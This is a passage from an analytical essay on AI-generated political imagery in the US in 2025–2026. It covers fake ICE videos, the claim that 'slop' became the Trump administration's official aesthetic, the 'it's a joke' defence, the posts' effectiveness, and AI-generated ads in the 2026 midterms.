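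The anti-ICE videos also include scenes other than fights. Briceño (2025) fact-checked an AI video of a Catholic priest turning agents away from his church, which had drawn support and thousands of shares on social media. The fakes have kept appearing since the excitement over Sora faded, and Sora's closure was in the news by March 2026. On December 2, 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows ICE Officer Arresting 'Judge Nadine Achebe Coleman'* (2026) addressed supposed bodycam footage of an arrest at a Virginia farmers' market and a supposed $32 million lawsuit.

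### Trust in real footage

Journalists have fallen for these videos too. In February 2026, the German public broadcaster ZDF recalled a correspondent from the United States after a report on ICE included an AI clip of children clinging to their mother during her arrest. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien noted that the clip still had its Sora watermark.

Researchers worry at least as much that people will stop believing real footage. In DW's *Are ICE fakes trying to drown out real videos?* (2026), Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank, warned that fakes could undermine trust in video evidence and in eyewitnesses. Brittani Kollar of MediaWise, a media literacy project, said viral deepfakes can crowd out real videos because more people watch them, which leads algorithms to favour them.

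In January 2026, federal agents killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, and bystanders' videos contradicted the official accounts of both deaths. DHS had said that Pretti drew a gun, but the footage showed it on his belt until an officer took it. People could still use genuine video to check official claims despite the many fakes, which is a reason to think the danger Radsch and Kollar describe had not yet fully arrived.

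*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) concludes from an eye-tracking experiment that people watch differently as soon as they know a video could be fake. Eye movements did not differ significantly between real and AI-generated videos, but viewers searched a video for anomalies when judging whether it was AI-generated. The experiment did not directly measure whether people trusted what they saw.

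Searching for anomalies also has limits as a defence. It would have exposed the "POICE" patch, but not the DHS clip of smugglers in "New York", which was genuine footage with a false label. John Cohen, a former DHS official, told the Post that people will stop listening to the department if they come to think it is inaccurate.

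## The argument that slop became the official look of the Trump administration

Six months before Koebler reported on the USA Journey 897 videos, Matthew Gault argued that the government was starting to look like the spammers. In *The AI Slop Presidency*, published by 404 Media on May 7, 2025, he wrote that Trump had found "an aesthetic to define his second term" in "grotesque AI slop".

Gault wrote after a weekend in which the administration posted at least seven pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered media. They showed Trump as a pope and as a muscular Star Wars warrior, and put people he had deported on imitations of Barack Obama's "Hope" poster. Gault called such images the "perfect artistic medium" for this presidency because they are "impulsively created, grotesque, and low-effort". He saw them as a continuation of Trump's first term, when the president regularly retweeted his supporters'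 memes. The Atlantic had already called slop the MAGA aesthetic in 2024, while Trump was still a candidate, and Gault added that Trump had brought the style into office.

Samantha Cole widened the claim that July in 404 Media's *White House Partners With PragerU to Make AI-Slopified Founding Fathers*. PragerU, a conservative nonprofit that makes educational videos, produced AI videos of people from the American Revolution for an exhibit about the period. Visitors open them by scanning a code. In one, John Adams says "facts do not care about our feelings", a line usually credited to the commentator Ben Shapiro. Cole wrote that slop "has become the aesthetic of the right" and that authoritarians around the world are embracing it. Her other examples were Trump's pope picture, the Gaza video and Kremer's Helene post, which are decent evidence of a habit on the American right but don't support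 her claim about other countries.

Gault returned to the subject in 2026, during the American war with Iran, in a 404 Media article on Iranian propaganda. Millions of people were watching LEGO-style AI cartoons made by an Iranian group called the Explosive News Team, including one set to a rap song about Trump being a loser. Gault called this a "slopaganda proxy war" and thought Iran was winning it because it aimed its cartoons at Americans in general, while Trump addressed a shrinking group of supporters.

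He also called the administration's aesthetic "fascist", citing the Ghibli-style images and the Sora videos of immigration raids. The raid videos are a poor example, because Koebler had concluded that the person behind them probably had no stake in American politics.

Koebler discussed slop on the podcast *What A Day* in October 2025. Crooked Media, which produces the podcast, said the interview covered what slop is, why it is so profitable and why it won't go away soon. The episode notes mention Trump's AI videos alongside fake firefighters and inspirational stories from "your MAGA aunt", but those are the show's examples. Gault made the argument about an official look, and Cole made a broader version of it.

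### How much slop, and how official

In *The AI president*, a PolitiFact analysis, Tuquero (2025) found 36 posts involving AI on Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration and late October 2025, and at least 14 on the White House's X account. That is about one a week from Trump and one every three weeks from the White House, a low rate for a style that supposedly defines a presidency. The weekend of seven posts that Gault described was unusually busy.

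Trump's AI posting accelerated in 2026. A Financial Times analysis, published in The Irish Times as *Inside Donald Trump’s AI slopaganda machine* (2026), found at least 75 apparent AI posts by Trump that year, with 57 in the first three weeks of May compared with eight in all of April. On May 9 he posted a picture of himself watching warships burn, and nine seconds later a caricature of the governor of Illinois surrounded by fast food. On July 26 he posted more than 40 AI images within hours, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026). PolitiFact had counted fewer than that over nine months.

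So Gault's description fits 2026 better than the spring when he wrote it. If slop has to come in bulk, 40 pictures in a day qualify much more clearly than one a week. Even so, the 75 posts were under 3 percent of the more than 2,700 that Trump had made by then. The Financial Times used a cautious method that probably missed some, but it would have had to miss a great many to raise that share much. If slop defines Trump's feed, it is because people notice it. His most shared AI post in PolitiFact's analysis, reshared 19,400 times, was a fake video of the Democratic leaders Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, with Jeffries in a sombrero.

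The evidence that slop became official is much stronger. The White House's X account has the gray check mark reserved for governments and passes from one administration to the next. The Trump administration has used it to post images of Trump as the pope, as a Jedi and as a king on an imitation magazine cover. In July 2025 the account posted that nothing in the Constitution says "we can't post banger memes". A year later it posted an AI video of Trump as the superhero Green Lantern, which The Daily Beast described in *Trump, 80, Cosplays as Superhero in Unhinged AI Slop Blitz*.

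The PragerU exhibit also has official standing. It was a joint project with the White House task force for the country's 250th anniversary, according to GBH's *Founders Museum from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* (2025), and it hung in a government building next to the White House. The videos end with a White House logo, though with a disclaimer that the partnership is not an endorsement of PragerU.

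### Who makes and chooses the posts

Gault calls the images "impulsively created", which conflates making a picture with posting it. Trump mostly seems to just post them. NBC News' *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes* found in autumn 2025 that many if not most of his AI posts appear to come from other people. Trump said he had nothing to do with making the pope picture. In June 2026 he shared an AI music video in which he rides a lion and plants a flag on the moon. A candidate he had backed was responsible for it, according to Salon's *Trump’s “hero image” includes lions, camels and motorcycles* (2026). The spammers Koebler studied made whatever Facebook's algorithm rewarded. Someone hoping for a repost from Trump has a simpler task, since his tastes are well known.

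Less is known about who chooses the posts. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt has said that Trump often posts directly, but the Financial Times could not establish how much of the feed is his own work. Citing the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times reported that Trump's executive assistant, Natalie Harp, often brings him printed drafts of posts, some of them repurposed from other accounts. *Trump Living in Alternate World of AI Slop, Insiders Say* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, regularly shows Trump memes aboard Air Force One.

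If anyone checks Trump's posts before they go up, they don't check thoroughly. In September 2025 he posted and then deleted a fake Fox News segment that showed him promoting "medbeds", imaginary beds said to cure diseases. The following February he posted a video about voter fraud that ended by showing Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. He deleted that too, saying he "didn't see the whole thing", and refused to apologize. It seems fair to call the posting itself "impulsive".

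The label "slop" doesn't suit the PragerU exhibit of 82 paintings, which people planned. Cella (2026) reports in *PragerU Created Exhibit for White House With the Help of Production AI* that PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, told the head of the White House's Domestic Policy Council that her one condition was that the exhibit be engaging. Cole's tests also suggest that the videos took effort, although she called them lazy. She tried to reproduce them with a cheap phone app, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, but none produced a match. HeyGen, a program that makes talking heads, came close after Hany Farid, a specialist in fake media at Berkeley, suggested it. Cole still judged PragerU's videos more heavily produced than anything she could make with HeyGen's free version. The videos could still be bad history and bad animation.

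### Does slop suit Trump's politics?

Gault wrote that slop suits a president who tries to overwhelm the system and an administration with "a hostile relationship with reality". Alice Marwick, who studies online disinformation, offers a fuller explanation in The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine*. She begins by noting that right-wing politicians and influencers have embraced slop and the left has not, even though Republicans and Democrats are growing suspicious of AI at about the same rate.

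Part of her answer is the administration's alliance with technology companies, which makes using AI a sign of loyalty. Another part is that image generators produce glossy, generic and mostly white people, which she thinks mirrors a Republican wish to erase differences. She contrasts this with Zohran Mamdani's videos for his New York mayoral campaign, which are full of gray hair, hijabs and imperfect faces. She also thinks AI solves a problem for propagandists, because "the most useful lies have no photographable evidence". For example, no newspaper could print a photograph of Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio, as Trump had claimed they did, because it never happened.

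Gault and Marwick agree that slop suits Trump, but Gault calls it grotesque and Marwick calls it "filtered and sanitized". PolitiFact's analysis suggests why both descriptions seem right. Of Trump's 36 posts, 21 promoted him or his administration and 12 degraded his opponents. The flattering posts tend to be airbrushed and the insulting ones ugly. Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, told the Financial Times that authoritarian state media repeatedly glorify the leader and construct an enemy. On that view, the administration's message is more consistent than its look.

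Marwick's best point, about evidence, applies to only some of the posts. Gault writes that the images that followed Trump's claim about the pets showed him as the saviour of cats and dogs, and nobody would offer such images as proof of anything.

The taste is also older than the technology, as Marwick says. The painter Jon McNaughton was already famous for pictures of Trump as a football player or a soldier facing down Democrats. Seth Cotlar, a historian Cole interviewed about PragerU, was eight during the 1976 bicentennial. He told her that most of what he absorbed then was "pretty schlocky", and mentioned a series of television spots sponsored by Shell. The Point's *AI Art and Kitsch* criticizes the habit of tying the movement's aesthetic failings to its political ones. That criticism is useful because Gault's objection to the administration's dishonesty would be just as strong if slop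 were good-looking.

The biggest difficulty for this argument comes from Gault's own article on Iran. If Iranian propagandists can use slop against Trump, and use it better than he does, it is hardly peculiar to him. Indian campaigns were using AI parodies in 2024, as New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* points out, and the fake videos of New York police arresting ICE agents serve Trump's opponents. Slop seems to suit anyone who wants to make a lot of vivid propaganda cheaply, and Trump seems to have been less inhibited about using it than other American politicians.

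### The defence that the posts are jokes

In October 2025, during the nationwide "No Kings" protests, Trump posted an AI video of himself in a crown, flying a jet and dropping what looked like excrement on the demonstrators. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, said Trump was "using satire to make a point" and "not calling for the murder of his political opponents" (Schneid and Chow, 2025, *How Trump's Use of AI Videos Is Changing His Political Playbook*, TIME). Vice President JD Vance had dismissed the sombrero video as a joke. Trump asked, "They can't take a joke?" when a reporter mentioned Catholics who disliked the pope picture.

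Nobody thought Trump had really bombed a protest. The demonstrators accused him of acting like a king, and he answered by playing one, which is recognizably a joke, if a crude one. So Johnson has a good reply to anyone who calls the video deceptive, but a weaker one to the complaint that a president shouldn't treat citizens that way for protesting. Jokes can also carry false claims. The sombrero video used a joke to promote the claim that Democrats had shut down the government to give illegal immigrants free healthcare, which PolitiFact rated false.

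Calling the videos jokes is also a convenient defence. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, told PolitiFact that the videos attract attention and then let the president say they were only a joke. In *Online humour meets AI* (Miansoni), Kurt Sengul of Macquarie University makes the related point that anyone who gets upset looks humourless. Trump does not always use this excuse, though. When religious conservatives objected in April 2026 to a picture of him as a Jesus-like healer, he said it was supposed to show him "as a doctor, making people better".

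The hardest case for this defence is a picture from January 2026. After officers arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, in Minnesota, the homeland security secretary's account posted a photograph of the arrest. The White House then posted an altered version that looked like an ordinary photograph but showed her crying. Huamani reported that Kaelan Dorr answered critics with his line about the memes continuing, and that another White House spokeswoman posted a message mocking them.

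David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said that calling the picture a "meme" seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, when its purpose was "much more ambiguous". The comparison with the Ghibli-style image is damaging to the White House because that image was plainly a drawing and, by the government's account, the woman in it really had wept, whereas Levy Armstrong's tears were invented. Viewers could check this only because another official had posted the original.

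Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, said that people who spend a lot of time online would immediately recognize the picture as a meme. Grandparents might not, he added, but "because it looks real" they would ask their families about it. He meant this as praise for how such a picture spreads, but his remark also implies that some viewers would mistake a fake photograph from the White House for a real one.

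"Slop" is also the wrong word for this picture, because somebody made a small, careful change to one real photograph and the result is neither grotesque nor surreal. Someone arguing about the administration's taste can easily overlook a picture like this, although it is more deceptive than the image of Trump as a Jedi.

### Whether the posts work

Schneid and Chow wrote that experts find Trump's AI posts "strikingly effective". Cayce Myers, a communication professor at Virginia Tech, told them that videos have more "traction" and "resonance" than still images and can help Trump reach younger voters. No one in the article offered a measurement of persuasion. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told the Financial Times that AI content is consistently among the most viewed online, which is evidence only that it attracts attention.

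Gault's numbers don't measure the effect of the posts either. He cited a Pew poll in which 61 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the war with Iran, but people can dislike a war, and the gas prices that come with it, without having seen a White House video. The millions of views for Iran's cartoons came from several platforms and an unknown mix of countries, so they don't show that Americans preferred the cartoons.

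His better evidence is the content of the posts. The White House was posting video game references that mean little to people outside a certain online culture, while almost everyone knows LEGO. Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy told him that White House videos resemble "group-chat in-jokes aimed at keeping cohesion". That is a plausible account of the intended audience, but other people see the posts too, and the cartoon of Basora-Gonzalez evidently disgusted many of them. Several of Gault's examples also mixed film or game clips with real footage of airstrikes, and Atherton's most repellent example was not made with AI. This suggests that the official style is the internet meme, whether or not it is made with AI.

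The posts can also offend Trump's base. He deleted the Jesus picture after complaints from conservatives such as the writer Megan Basham, who called it "OUTRAGEOUS blasphemy". New Lines concludes that his supporters, who used to take him seriously but not literally, had begun to do both. The reaction to one picture is weak evidence for such a large change, especially since the same supporters had tolerated the earlier picture of him as pope.

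Another possible audience is Trump himself, and some of the pictures may need to persuade only him. Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the University of Pennsylvania told the Financial Times that the posts were like "a mental readout of his fantasy life". According to Landymore, by the autumn of 2026 a White House official was using "AI slop" to describe part of what Trump surrounded himself with as the midterm elections approached.

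### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns adopted AI on a large scale that year. Michael Franz and Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, first counted about $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated ads in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). By mid-October the project's total was 220 ads and at least $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 amount works out to only about $60,000.

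Deck reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Republicans could use AI, for example, to show an opponent beside a polarizing Democrat such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times passage in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters' worries about fakes would make the technology a liability, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026).

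These figures support Cole's claim about the American right better than anything she could cite in July 2025. They support Gault's claim less directly, because campaigns and their allies paid for the ads, not the government. Not all of the ads were slop, since the Wesleyan count includes any ad made partly with AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, described uses ranging from replacing stock footage to faking a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. More than 70 percent of the videos did not disclose the use of AI.

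The spending shows what Republican strategists expected to work, but not whether it worked. Spencer Pratt, a reality television star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles that year with a series of AI videos. The best known got more than five million views on X and shows him leading a crowd throwing tomatoes at Democrats. He lost, though a Republican-aligned candidate in Los Angeles would probably have struggled with any kind of advertising.
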